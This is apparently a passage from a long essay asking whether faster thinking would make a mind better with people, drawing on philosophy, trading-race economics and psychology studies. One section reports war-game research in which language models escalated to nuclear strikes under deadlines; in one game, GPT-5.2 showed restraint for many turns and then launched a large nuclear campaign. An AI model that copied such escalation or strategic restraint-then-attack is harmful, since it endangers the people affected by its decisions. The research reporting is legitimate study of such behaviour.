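A reader points out in a reply on the same page that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies of it could work together. This is a good reason not to assume that clever machines will be socially helpless. But the argument depends on social skill and the number of copies, not on clock speed, and it is about getting one's way rather than treating people well.

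A lack of standing limits what good judgement can achieve without necessarily making the judgement worse. In practice, standing and judgement are connected, because people confide in those they trust. If Ana's brother has told their grandmother that he is frightened of what happens when their father gets worse, a few seconds' thought can give her a better judgement of the situation than Ana has. Ana could think about it for a year of her own time without learning that he was frightened.

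### What Yudkowsky wanted besides speed

Ana might still want to hurt her brother even if she had all the facts and everyone's trust. Yudkowsky argues that charisma comes from the brain, but his early paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) doesn't rely on faster thinking to get rid of hatred. In it, he asks what goal people should give a superintelligent AI. His answer, roughly, is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on those wishes where they agreed. He wasn't writing a theory of how to treat people, and he warned that the paper was going out of date as he wrote it. But it treats faster thinking as only one of four parts of improving a person.

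His example of knowing more is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would ask for that box if he knew.

Yudkowsky's example of thinking faster is about fetching a banana. Someone plans to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. The person wants the same banana throughout, and nobody else's feelings are involved. A person thinking at ordinary speed could get the same extra thought by waiting a week. Yudkowsky then says he is "arbitrarily" stretching "think faster" to include thinking smarter, through changes such as adding neurons, so the phrase covers part of what Bostrom would later call quality superintelligence.

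Yudkowsky discusses hatred under "were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky imagines reducing Fred's hatred and concludes that Fred would then be horrified by the plan. Fred changes his mind because he hates less, and Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that a week's thought would have had the same effect.

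Fred might notice that his reasons don't match his principles, or he might spend the week improving his case against Steve. Yudkowsky leaves some room for the better outcome when he says that people may want things they wouldn't want to want if they knew more and thought faster. He also defines wisdom partly in terms of faster thinking. Asking what people would mean by "wisdom" if they were wiser would be circular, so he suggests asking what they would mean by it if they knew more and thought faster, and then asking the wiser people who result the same question. But when he lists the reasons people's wishes conflict, he expects faster thinking to fix only "poor solutions to cognitive problems", and he lists unwelcome impulses separately.

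Yudkowsky also separates thinking from growing up. To explain how the procedure might work, he imagines finding out what someone would believe after a year of sitting and thinking, and also after fifty years of growing up. The growing up has to happen among other people. He warns against basing the procedure on the person someone would become if they made all their decisions "alone in a padded cell", because the result would be unrealistic and would leave out the social forces that help to make people nice. Like Gwern's researcher in the time chamber, the person in the cell has no one to catch their mistakes, but they also have no one to help them become kinder.

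Yudkowsky used invented examples to clarify what he meant by improving a person, so they are not evidence that faster thinking leaves hatred unchanged. They do show that someone who thinks very highly of intelligence can still expect improving a person to take more than speed.

### A perfect judge who needn't be quick

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any "ideal observer", someone with perfect judgement, would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six qualities Firth gave this observer, and quickness isn't among them. The table adds what extra thinking time could contribute to each quality.

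| Quality | Meaning | What extra thinking time could do |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows all the facts, apart from moral ones | Work out what follows from known facts, but not find new ones |
| Omnipercipient | Can picture and use all the facts at once | Help someone go through each person's position in turn, though keeping them all in mind also takes memory |
| Disinterested | Isn't swayed by a personal stake | Help someone notice a bias, or find better excuses for it |
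| Dispassionate | Isn't swayed by emotion | Help only if the person uses the time to calm down |
| Consistent | Judges like cases alike | Help a good deal |
| Otherwise normal | Is an ordinary person in other ways | Nothing |

Speed helps consistency the most, because checking it is tedious. If Ana compared 100 of her past judgements about relatives with one another, she would have 4,950 pairs to check. At a minute a pair, that would take about 83 hours, or about 50 minutes of outside time if she thought 100 times faster. She might find that she forgave a cousin for the same thing she now holds against her brother. Either forgiving her brother or getting angry with the cousin would make her judgements consistent.

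Giubilini and Savulescu see lack of time as a large part of why people fail to act on their values. Someone who cares about the environment puts a cup in the wrong bin because they don't have time to find out what it is made of, and a shopper who cares about animals can't investigate every box of eggs. More time and information would fix failures like these, so Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would gather the facts and give advice based on the user's own values, faster than a brain could. But they also describe failures that faster thinking wouldn't fix, such as those of people who believe in equality but whose judgements are distorted by racist intuitions, and people who oppose violence but become aggressive when their blood sugar is low.

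Firth accepted that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe prefers a more human judge, the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. In Smith's account, people build up this spectator gradually as they learn to see themselves through others' eyes, discover that real onlookers can be biased or badly informed, and imagine a fairer one. Repeatedly taking other people's point of view also makes them more impartial, because they see their own passions reflected more weakly in others. If Smith was right, years of dealing with each other give people some of the calm and fairness that Firth's observer has by definition.

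A spectator built up in this way can inherit a society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, someone might carefully weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only the slaveholders. Ben-Moshe argues that people get past this when they stop putting arbitrary limits on who counts. This requires no new facts, so extra thought could in principle be enough. But slaveholders had their whole lives to think about it, and many never changed their minds.

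Fast minds needn't grow up alone. A hundred emulations running at 100 times human speed could live together, fall out, make up and learn how the others see them, and fifty years of this would take six months in the outside world. They would come to know each other very well, while Ana might have had dinner with her brother three times in the same six months.

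## The view that speed makes judgement worse

Even if the doubts described so far are right, a fast mind would judge people no worse than a slow one. Some people expect it to judge them worse. They cite the old belief that good decisions take time. They also worry that a fast mind's rivals might be just as fast, and that its human friends would seem almost frozen to it.

### The old advice to take one's time

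In *Of deliberation*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes deliberation, which takes time, from good guessing, which is quick and involves no reasoning. He repeats a common saying that "execution should be swift, but deliberation slow".

A guess is quick because it skips the reasoning, but a fast mind needn't skip any, so the saying counts less against fast minds than it seems to. Aristotle also allows that one person may reach the right conclusion slowly and another rapidly, and asks only that they reach it at the right time. His other conditions, that the conclusion is good and that the person reaches it on the right grounds, have nothing to do with pace. He denies that a vicious man has deliberated well even if the man correctly calculates how to get what he wants.

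The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *On Anger*, calls delay the greatest remedy for anger. He gives several reasons, and a fast mind would benefit from some more than others.

One reason is that people get angry before they have formed an opinion. Seneca wants them to ask whether the other person acted on purpose, by mistake or under orders, and whether they have ever done the same thing themselves. Answering these questions takes thinking time, and someone who thinks fast has plenty of it.

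Another reason speed can make judgement worse is that some of the facts may not be available yet. Seneca points out that a judge deciding a case about a trivial sum would hear witnesses and both sides over more than one sitting, yet people condemn a friend on the spot. However fast a person thinks, they have to wait long enough for the friend to explain.

He also says that the first heat of anger dies down, and that some wrongs seem lighter after as little as an hour. For a mind that runs faster than a human's, it is unclear whether this means an hour on the clock or an hour of the mind's own time. A faithful emulation of an angry person would presumably cool down at its own speed, so an hour of its own time might be enough, but other digital minds might not work that way.

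Burton's *The Best Cure May Also Be the Simplest* retells a story about a much simpler delay. The philosopher Athenodorus told the emperor Augustus to say and do nothing in anger until he had gone through the 24 letters of the Greek alphabet. If that takes a human 12 seconds, an emulation at 100 times human speed would finish in about an eighth of a second. The recital might break the emulation's train of thought just as well, but it wouldn't give the other person time to say "sorry, that came out wrong", as a 12-second delay would.

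Seneca is less confident about delay elsewhere in the same work. He calls it a slow remedy for a hasty disorder, to be used only when others have failed, because anger reaches full strength as soon as it begins. In one of his stories, Plato is about to beat a slave when he notices that he is angry, and stops with his hand in the air. If Plato had thought 100 times faster, he would have had much longer to notice. Seneca even praises speed that can stop on command and slow from a run to a walk. A mind running on digital hardware can slow down like this if it wants to.

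Both philosophers warn against thinking too little, and Seneca also warns against acting before the facts are known. These warnings count against a higher clock speed only if the mind acts as soon as it feels ready.

### When rivals are fast too

A fast thinker may not be free to wait. Suppose Ana and her brother disagree about whether their father should sell his house, and both know that their father tends to side with whoever explains the issue to him first. At ordinary speed, her brother would think for an hour before messaging their father, so Ana would have to send her message within the hour. She wants to ask their grandmother some questions first, and their grandmother takes 20 minutes to answer each one.

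Ana's thinking time is the outside time before the deadline multiplied by her speed-up factor:

| Case | Outside time Ana has | Ana's thinking time | Answers she can get from their grandmother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at ordinary speed | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |
| Ana 100 times faster, her brother at ordinary speed | 60 minutes | 100 hours | 3 |
| Both 100 times faster | 36 seconds | 60 minutes | 0 |
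| Both 100 times faster, and her brother halves his thinking to get in first | 18 seconds | 30 minutes | 0 |

Ana gains a great deal when only she is fast. Once her brother is equally fast, she is back to an hour of thought, and she can no longer get their grandmother's answers in time, because their grandmother hasn't sped up. Speed can make judgement worse in this way. In the drift diffusion model, a listener who relies on outside evidence makes more errors when they have to answer sooner, however fast they think.

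The last row shows a different problem. Each of them can win by thinking a little less than the other, so they may end up thinking less than they did at the start. The contest causes this, not clock speed, since two ordinary people racing to tell their father would be tempted in the same way.

Financial markets give the best-documented case of such a race. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) used price records accurate to the millisecond to study pairs of investments whose prices normally move together, such as a futures contract and a fund that both follow the same index of American shares. When one price rises, the other takes a moment to catch up. A trader who is quick enough can make a nearly certain profit by selling the more expensive investment and buying the cheaper one, which economists call arbitrage.

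In 2005 the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds, too short for a person to react to. By 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds, yet the opportunities stayed equally profitable throughout, according to a summary of the study in *Research Spotlight*, published by the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks. A trader whose computers became 14 times faster over those six years would have had about as many computing steps per opportunity in 2011 as in 2005, while one whose computers stayed the same speed would have had about a fourteenth as many.

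Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimated that traders were still racing for about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets, with six firms accounting for more than 80% of race wins and losses. For the largest British companies, they found about one race a minute in each company's shares, most commonly lasting between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They timed the races, not how long each opportunity lasted, so these figures don't continue the earlier trend. Nobody can deliberate in millionths of a second, so traders do their thinking beforehand and leave a program to act on it.

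Budish and colleagues blame the race on exchanges handling orders one at a time, which rewards whoever is first by any margin. They propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. An order that arrives at the start of the interval would have no advantage over one that arrives near the end. Ana's father could do something similar by announcing that he won't read any messages until the evening. She and her brother would then gain nothing by rushing, and would have all day to think and to ask their grandmother.

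### From markets to negotiations and crises

Speed is less of an advantage in most dealings between people than it is in trading. A trader can profit without anyone's goodwill, but a negotiator needs the other side to agree, and a human on the other side will take the usual time to answer. Speed matters more when someone else could take the deal first, as when two employers want to hire the same person.

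In a crisis between states, a government that expects an attack may believe it has to strike first, and so has to decide quickly. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to see things from their opponent's side, or slow the problem down so that people can decide more calmly. Both governments might be safer if they agreed to wait a day. They would have to trust each other to do so, because there is usually no authority that can impose a delay on both, as a stock exchange can on its traders.

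Researchers have begun to test how language models behave under deadlines in such situations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the more aggressive actions on a scale up to 1,000. Twelve games had a deadline written into the story, and the other nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns.

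OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline than in open-ended games. The median of its most aggressive action per game was 175 in open-ended games, about the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with a deadline, beyond threatening to strike the enemy's homeland. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 with or without a deadline.

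Payne counted the deadlines in turns, so the models could think as long before each move as they could in the open-ended games, and haste doesn't explain the change. The deadline changed what was at stake. A losing side can hope to recover in an open-ended crisis, but on the last turn it has nothing left to protect by holding back. King's College London calls this a "now-or-never" dynamic in *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

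In one of these games, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. The simulation sometimes made actions more extreme by accident, and here it turned the campaign into all-out war. GPT-5.2's opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had noted the restraint and predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. Gemini had plenty of evidence of its rival's behaviour, but nearly all of it came from before the deadline mattered. Whether GPT-5.2 showed bad judgement depends on the standard, because it won more often by the rules of the game, but in a way few people would want a real leader to win.

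In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model play a manager and a job candidate, with four, five or six minutes to agree on things such as salary and holidays. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. Copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when the researchers told them the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when each message came with a note of the time left. With a limit on the number of messages instead, they reached a deal about 99% of the time.

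So the copies knew how to negotiate, and their first offers were worth about the same with or without the time notes. But they turned down acceptable offers as if there were time for better ones. Longer deadlines also helped, with the odds that a copy accepted a given offer about five times as high with six minutes as with four. Faster thinking would have done little for them, because the average negotiation ran to about 630 words, which take over four minutes to say. Even with the time notes, most negotiations ended without a deal. An emulation could keep a clock in view, but if it felt it had hours to improve an offer, it might still forget that the other person had to leave soon.

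### Living among slower people

When two people talk, the gap between one finishing and the other starting is usually about 0.2 seconds. For a mind running 10,000 times faster, that gap feels like 33 minutes. If Ana ran at that speed, a three-second remark from her brother would last more than eight hours for her, and a half-second look of annoyance on his face would last almost an hour and a half.

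That gives Ana a lot of time to take offence. Seneca complains that people get furious at a look or a smile because they interpret it in the worst way, and says that a suspicious person can always find grounds for suspicion. Ana knows that her brother isn't glaring at her for an hour and a half, but after the first twenty minutes it may start to feel as if he is.

Vinge doesn't explain the guess that a mind sped up a million times would burn out within weeks. Three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 years for the mind, so the guess is not very pessimistic. A mind only 100 times faster than a human would need more than five centuries of outside time to live that long, so the guess gives no reason to expect it to burn out soon.

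Others expect loneliness to cause trouble much earlier. In online forum debates, some compare life at a million times human speed to solitary confinement. One person argued that few hermits have gone as long as ten years without human contact, while a mind at that speed would live through ten years in under six minutes. Defenders of fast minds replied that writers and monks seek out solitude, and that email works well between people who live at different speeds. They also pointed out that the mind could slow down whenever it wanted company, whereas a prisoner can't choose to leave solitary confinement.

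Defenders also suggested making two or three fast minds so they could keep each other company. A critic answered that minds with a fast society of their own would probably not care much about humans, whom they could barely talk to. If so, company would protect a fast mind's sanity but would not improve how it treats slower people.

Hanson expects that most of this isolation would never arise. Emulations would cluster at a few speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below, because those that often talk to each other gain from running at the same speed. Those that often talked to humans would run at close to human speed. If two emulations at neighbouring speeds talked without adjusting, a gap of 0.2 seconds for the slower one would feel like 1.6 seconds to the faster one, which is awkward but bearable.

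Hanson suggests that the slower emulation could also move to faster hardware for the length of a conversation. This needn't cost much. If running eight times faster costs eight times as much per second, a conversation that takes an eighth of the time costs about the same in total, apart from the cost of moving. Humans can't move to faster hardware, so an emulation talking to a human has to be the one that changes speed.

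Distance limits this solution at very high thinking speeds, because no signal can travel faster than light. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, which he expects to be typical, would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delays. By the same arithmetic, the limit would be 1.5 kilometres at 10,000 times human speed and 15 metres at a million times.

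Matching speeds also means giving up the extra time to think before replying. Hanson notes that the more an argument matters, the more each side can gain by thinking faster than the other, which gives bosses another reason to run faster than their staff. A fast boss could take time to study a slower worker's face while always appearing composed. Such a boss might read people very well but hear very little honest criticism.

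Faster minds would also age sooner, which could improve or worsen their judgement. Hanson expects most emulations to have lived for 50 years or more, making them more trusting, composed and agreeable than younger ones, and less inclined to lie. But he also expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty years pass in eleven days and three centuries in less than four months. If Ana left the dinner table and ran at that speed, she might return within two weeks with the patience of a much older woman, while her brother was still annoyed about what she had said.

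## Whether quick-thinking people are better with other people

Nobody can make a person think 100 times faster and observe how she deals with others, but people already differ in how quickly they think. If speed helps a mind deal with others, quick thinkers should be better at it, on average, than slow ones. This test is rough because quick and slow thinkers differ in many other ways, and the differences in their speed are tiny compared with a factor of 100. But psychologists have a good deal of data on whether quick thinkers are better with other people.

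### Quick answers and charm

William von Hippel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and colleagues ran two studies with 417 people in total, recruited in small groups of friends. Each person took intelligence and personality tests, then answered 30 easy questions, such as "Name a precious gem", as quickly as possible. In the second study they also raced to locate a dot or identify a pattern. Their friends rated their charisma and social skills. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, friends rated quicker people as more charismatic, even after the researchers took intelligence and personality into account. The researchers found no sign that quicker people were better at handling conflict or interpreting others' feelings, though they had expected both.

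Von Hippel gave the wording of the questions in a Harvard Business Review interview, *Fast Thinkers Are More Charismatic*. In the first study, the charisma score combined ratings of how charismatic, quick-witted and funny someone was. Being quick-witted is close to being quick, so friends could give a fast talker a higher score without being charmed. The social skills score combined ratings of how well someone handled conflict, how comfortable they were in different social settings and how well they interpreted feelings. When speed didn't predict this score, the team added three more questions in the second study, including one about putting people at ease. Speed still didn't predict it, and von Hippel couldn't explain why.

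The result is a problem for the view that speed helps with people, because the researchers' explanation of why quickness might matter resembles the account of Ana at dinner. The Atlantic's *Quick Thinkers Seem Charismatic, Even If They're Not That Smart* quotes their suggestion that quick people can consider many replies in the short time before they must answer, and can cover up a bad first reaction with a better one. Von Hippel gave the example of a brother who phoned their parents to say he was getting married. The parents thought he was too young, and they congratulated him only after a long pause that nobody could undo. If covering up first reactions were a large part of handling conflict, quick people should have scored higher on handling conflict too.

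The fast people in the study may not have been fast enough for a benefit to show. They could name a gem in 400 milliseconds, while slow people took more than 900. In Ana's two-second pause, someone a little over twice as fast as her could do thinking that would take her about four and a half seconds, whereas the emulation could do 200 seconds' worth. The study therefore counts against the idea that a bit more speed makes people noticeably better with others, but it can't show what a 100-fold speed-up would do.

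Friends' ratings are also an uncertain measure of social skill. People tend not to stay friends with someone who handles conflict terribly, so the worst cases may be missing. But the ratings did show a link between speed and charisma, so they had some value. Von Hippel didn't treat charisma as a form of kindness. To seem charismatic, a person has to quickly say something unexpected, which raises the risk of saying something stupid or offensive.

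### The gap before a reply

People do seem to like quick replies. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 students, most of them strangers to each other. Afterwards each student watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. Students felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps between turns, and during the quicker stretches of a given conversation. Their partner's quickness mattered more than their own. Students who replied quickly across all their conversations left their partners feeling more connected, with a strong correlation of about .63. (A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly.)

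Twenty-two of the students came back for 65 more conversations, this time with close friends. These friends felt connected almost throughout, but again felt a little more connected when replies came faster.

To test whether quick replies create an impression by themselves, the researchers took short clips from six of the conversations and changed only the gaps between turns, which originally averaged about 280 milliseconds. They cut the gaps to a fifth of their length in one version and doubled them in another, and 450 listeners each heard one version of every clip. Listeners thought that the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter, and that the speakers enjoyed the conversation less when the gaps were longer.

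A quick reply makes a good impression whether or not any understanding lies behind it, though in real conversations some often does. The usual gap between turns is only a third of the time people need to name an object on sight. To reply that fast, people have to predict what their partner will say and prepare an answer while still listening. They might manage this because they think quickly, because they are paying close attention or because the topic is easy. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* found that people who showed more signs of good listening replied faster, and so did their partners. A quick reply may therefore reflect interest in the other person as much as speed of thought.

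Templeton and colleagues call the gap an honest signal because it is too short for people to control consciously. A fast emulation could control it. At 100 times human speed, 200 milliseconds would seem like 20 seconds to Ana, so she could choose whichever gap would make her brother feel heard. If he knew this, he would have little reason to trust the signal.

The conversations were also friendly, between people with nothing to settle. Templeton and colleagues point out that people in an argument often jump in and talk over each other, so a quick reply may mean that nobody is listening. People don't always mind a silence, either. A later study is titled *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. Ana's two-second limit may be stricter in a job interview than with a brother.

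### Hard problems and other people's faces

Quickness has a clearer link with abstract reasoning. One analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 people found that those with higher intelligence scores tended to have shorter reaction times. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, tested 200 people aged 17 to 30. Participants watched one, two or four rectangles on a screen and pressed a key as soon as a plus sign appeared in one. Their speed correlated at .42 with their scores on a set of visual puzzles.

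Part of that link arose because the puzzles had a time limit of three or four minutes per set, and quick people got through more of them. When Borter and colleagues adjusted for this, the correlation was slightly lower. They then separated people's basic quickness from how much they slowed down when they had more rectangles to watch. Basic quickness was related only to getting through the puzzles in time. People who slowed down less as the choice became harder reasoned better.

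Good reasoners take longer than others on hard problems. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed results from 1,176 adults who had worked through up to 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard, with no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores were quicker on simple timed tasks and gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles, but they took longer than lower scorers to reach a correct answer on the remaining sixteen.

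The test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers saw more of the hard puzzles and would have had a longer average time even if they weren't slower on any puzzle. Schirner and colleagues removed this problem by comparing people puzzle by puzzle. But the comparison used only correct answers, and a weak solver who gets a hard puzzle right may just have made a quick, lucky guess.

Schirner and colleagues think that hard puzzles take longer because people have to solve several parts and remember the results before drawing a conclusion. They also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. The models of better solvers made fewer mistakes on a simulated decision but took longer, while some other models decided too early. In terms of the drift diffusion model, good solvers seem to take in evidence quickly and wait for more of it when a problem is hard.

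A quarrel can be like one of the later puzzles. Ana has to combine what her brother said last year, what he said tonight, and the fact that their father is listening. Someone who handles this well might be quick at each step and still slow to answer. Unlike someone solving a puzzle, though, Ana may not have all the information she needs about her brother.

People who do well on intelligence tests tend to be only slightly better at recognising emotions from faces, voices and gestures, with an average correlation of .19 across 133 samples. The correlation was about the same for tests of processing speed as for tests of reasoning, memory or learned knowledge. In a separate analysis of 3,583 people, intelligence correlated at .24 with scores on the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, in which people see photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person pictured is thinking or feeling.

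Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues, in *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, found a much higher figure, .55, when they combined several kinds of emotional expression. They found no link between intelligence and how well people recognised whose face they saw. The .55 figure may be an outlier, but the analysis of 133 samples also found stronger links for more reliable tests and for tests that showed face, voice and body together, so the average of .19 may be too low.

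The table shows each correlation as a chance, assuming that both abilities follow a bell curve. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| Abilities compared | Correlation | Chance that someone above average at one is above average at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition and intelligence, 133 samples | .19 | 56% |
| Eyes test and intelligence | .24 | 58% |
| Quick key presses and visual puzzles (Borter and colleagues) | .42 | 64% |
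| Combined emotion recognition and intelligence (Connolly and colleagues) | .55 | 69% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Borter and colleagues used a statistical method that filters out measurement error, which makes correlations larger. Even so, the average link between quickness and recognising emotions is weak.

Tests show a weak link where the friends' ratings in von Hippel's study showed none, but both results can be right. Suppose that quickness correlates at .19 with a real skill at reading feelings, and that friends' ratings correlate at .4 with that skill. Quickness would then correlate with the ratings at only about .08, and a study of 417 people would probably miss a correlation that small.

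### Speeding up the same brain

All these comparisons are between different people, and something else about quick people might explain why they do better. For example, reaction time is a better predictor of when people will die than high blood pressure or obesity. That suggests quick reactions are partly a sign of a healthy body, which might also help someone reason well. Schirner and colleagues also mention that people who train to get faster at timed tasks don't improve on tasks they haven't practised, which is another reason to doubt that speed itself helps.

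A drug trial tests the question more directly because it can compare the same brain at two speeds. The person's memories, education and temper are the same in both conditions, much as an emulation would share them with the original. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) used nicotine, absorbed through the skin, to speed up people's thinking. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew who had had the drug, so their expectations couldn't easily affect the results.

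*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 47 people took part twice, once with nicotine and once with a placebo. In a memory task, they held a short list in mind and decided whether a new item was on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times. It also brought forward the P3, a brain wave whose timing researchers use as a sign of how soon the brain has evaluated what it sees. Their intelligence test scores didn't change significantly. The researchers concluded that speed doesn't cause intelligence, and that some structural property of the brain may produce both.

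The trial is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. If nicotine had no effect on the scores, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, which is slightly above the usual 5% cut-off. The effect size was .05 for intelligence scores, compared with .08 for reaction times and .12 for the P3. With only 47 people, the trial can't rule out a small real effect.

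We should also expect a small increase in speed to have only a small effect. If a drug shortened every mental step by 5%, someone who normally reached 30 questions on a timed test would reach 31 or 32, and might get one more right. Without a time limit, they would give the same answers slightly sooner, unless they used the saved time to think further.

Nicotine is a poor stand-in for a faster computer because it speeds up some processes and disrupts others. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found small to moderate improvements in fine movement, attention and memory, so some of the apparent gain in mental speed might come from faster fingers. A Danish experiment with 24 non-smokers tried to avoid this problem by scoring only accuracy. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* quotes the researcher's conclusion that people on nicotine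 were faster but performed worse. Schubert and colleagues probably didn't measure only faster fingers, because the P3 also came earlier, and it doesn't depend on pressing a button.

The trial also tested only reasoning. A trial more relevant to Ana would give people nicotine or a placebo, then have them guess a stranger's feelings or settle a disagreement.

### When thoughts race

Other psychologists have tried to speed up people's thoughts without drugs. *Psychological Effects of Thought Acceleration* (Pronin, Jacobs and Wegner, 2008) reports six experiments, most of them small. In the first, 79 students had ten minutes to think of ways to earn a year's college tuition in a summer. The researchers told half of them to let their minds race and write down every idea, and the others to stop to judge each idea and write down only good ones.

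The racing group were in a better mood afterwards and wrote an average of 15.6 ideas, against 6.8 in the careful group. Two research assistants rated the racing group's ideas as less creative, even when they counted only the first seven from each student. Students in the racing group thought 44% of their own ideas were good, compared with 57% in the careful group. Multiplying the averages gives roughly seven good ideas per student in the racing group and four in the careful group.

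Those numbers fit the view that speed produces more ideas without adding wisdom, but having more ideas can still help. If Ana can think of seven decent replies and eight bad ones, and has time to choose, she is better off than with four decent replies and three bad ones. If she says whatever comes to mind first, she is worse off. The instructions told the racing group to skip choosing, so the drop in quality probably came from not judging ideas rather than from thinking faster.

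Some of the other experiments avoided this problem by controlling the pace of what people saw or read. In one, students described a silent episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy* as they watched it. Those who saw it at eight times normal speed felt better afterwards than those who saw a clip at normal speed. In another, 33 students read aloud an account of an ordinary day in a student's life. Their mood improved when the text appeared at about twice their normal reading speed and got worse at about half. An earlier experiment, *Manic Thinking*, found that fast reading improved people's mood even when the sentences were depressing.

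A good mood may make someone easier to live with, but fast thinking also seems to make people bolder. In *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking*, Chandler and Pronin (2012) had about three dozen students read trivia aloud at roughly twice or half the normal pace. The students then pumped up virtual balloons, earning five cents for each pump but losing the money if the balloon burst. Fast readers pumped more and burst more balloons. Nobody read at a normal pace, so it isn't clear whether fast reading made people bolder or slow reading made them more cautious. In a second experiment, 52 students watched videos of similar scenes, such as waterfalls and iguanas, cut at different speeds. Those who saw the fastest cuts said they were more likely to take risks such as having unprotected sex in the next six months.

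Boldness could help or hurt in a quarrel, because it takes some nerve both to apologise first and to bring up a sore subject such as money. None of these experiments measured how people treated others.

In *Thought Speed, Mood, and the Experience of Mental Motion*, Pronin and Jacobs argue that fast, varied thinking tends to make people happy, while fast, repetitive thinking can make them anxious. Ana would probably feel better if she spent her 200 seconds looking at her brother's remark from different sides than if she kept replaying it, which could make her anxious.

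These results probably would not carry over to an emulation. The researchers sped up the information people received while their brains ran at the usual speed. A fast emulation talking to a human would instead receive information far too slowly. The effect on mood also seemed to come partly from people noticing that they were thinking fast. If every process in Ana's mind sped up by the same factor, she would feel no faster than usual. Everyone else would seem slower to her, and in the reading experiment, slow text put people in a worse mood.

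### Older people and other people's quarrels

Ageing is a kind of natural experiment, because people eventually think more slowly while gaining decades of experience with others. Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, asked a representative sample of adults in one community to read stories about conflicts between groups and between individuals, then predict how each conflict would unfold. Older people considered several points of view, allowed for compromise and recognised the limits of what they knew more often than young and middle-aged people did, despite scoring lower on abstract reasoning. Professional counsellors and researchers on wisdom endorsed the system for scoring people's reasoning about the conflicts.

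The comparison works only if the older people thought more slowly, and that depends on their age. In the data that von Krause and colleagues analysed, mental speed, measured by the drift rate, rose until about age 30 and didn't clearly decline until about 60. The data came from a single task, sorting words and pictures into categories, and from people of different ages rather than the same people over time. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* used many tasks and found a similar rise until about 30, but then a steady decline until about 60. If the first pattern is right, a wiser 50-year-old doesn't show that people can get wiser while slowing down, because they haven't slowed down much.

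Grossmann's result holds up fairly well against this objection. According to HealthDay (2010), the wiser group was aged 60 and over, and von Krause and colleagues also say that mental speed falls at that age. So people can apparently reason better about conflicts at an age when they think more slowly. This doesn't show that slowing down made them wiser, because they had also had more years of marriage, work and bereavement, and had grown up at a different time from the younger participants.

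Speed also had little chance to matter in this task, because participants were thinking about a story, with nobody waiting for a reply or about to walk out. An older woman might give excellent advice about Ana's quarrel and still say the wrong thing when her own brother snaps at her.

Later studies have given mixed results. Grossmann and colleagues interviewed people in the American Midwest and the Tokyo area about similar conflicts. Older Americans again gave wiser answers than younger ones, but older Japanese people did not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Wisdom Really Come with Age?* The review *Aging and wisdom* describes two further studies that found no difference between age groups, including one on personal conflicts among American adults. If living longer does help, the benefit seems to depend on where people live and which conflicts they are asked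 about.

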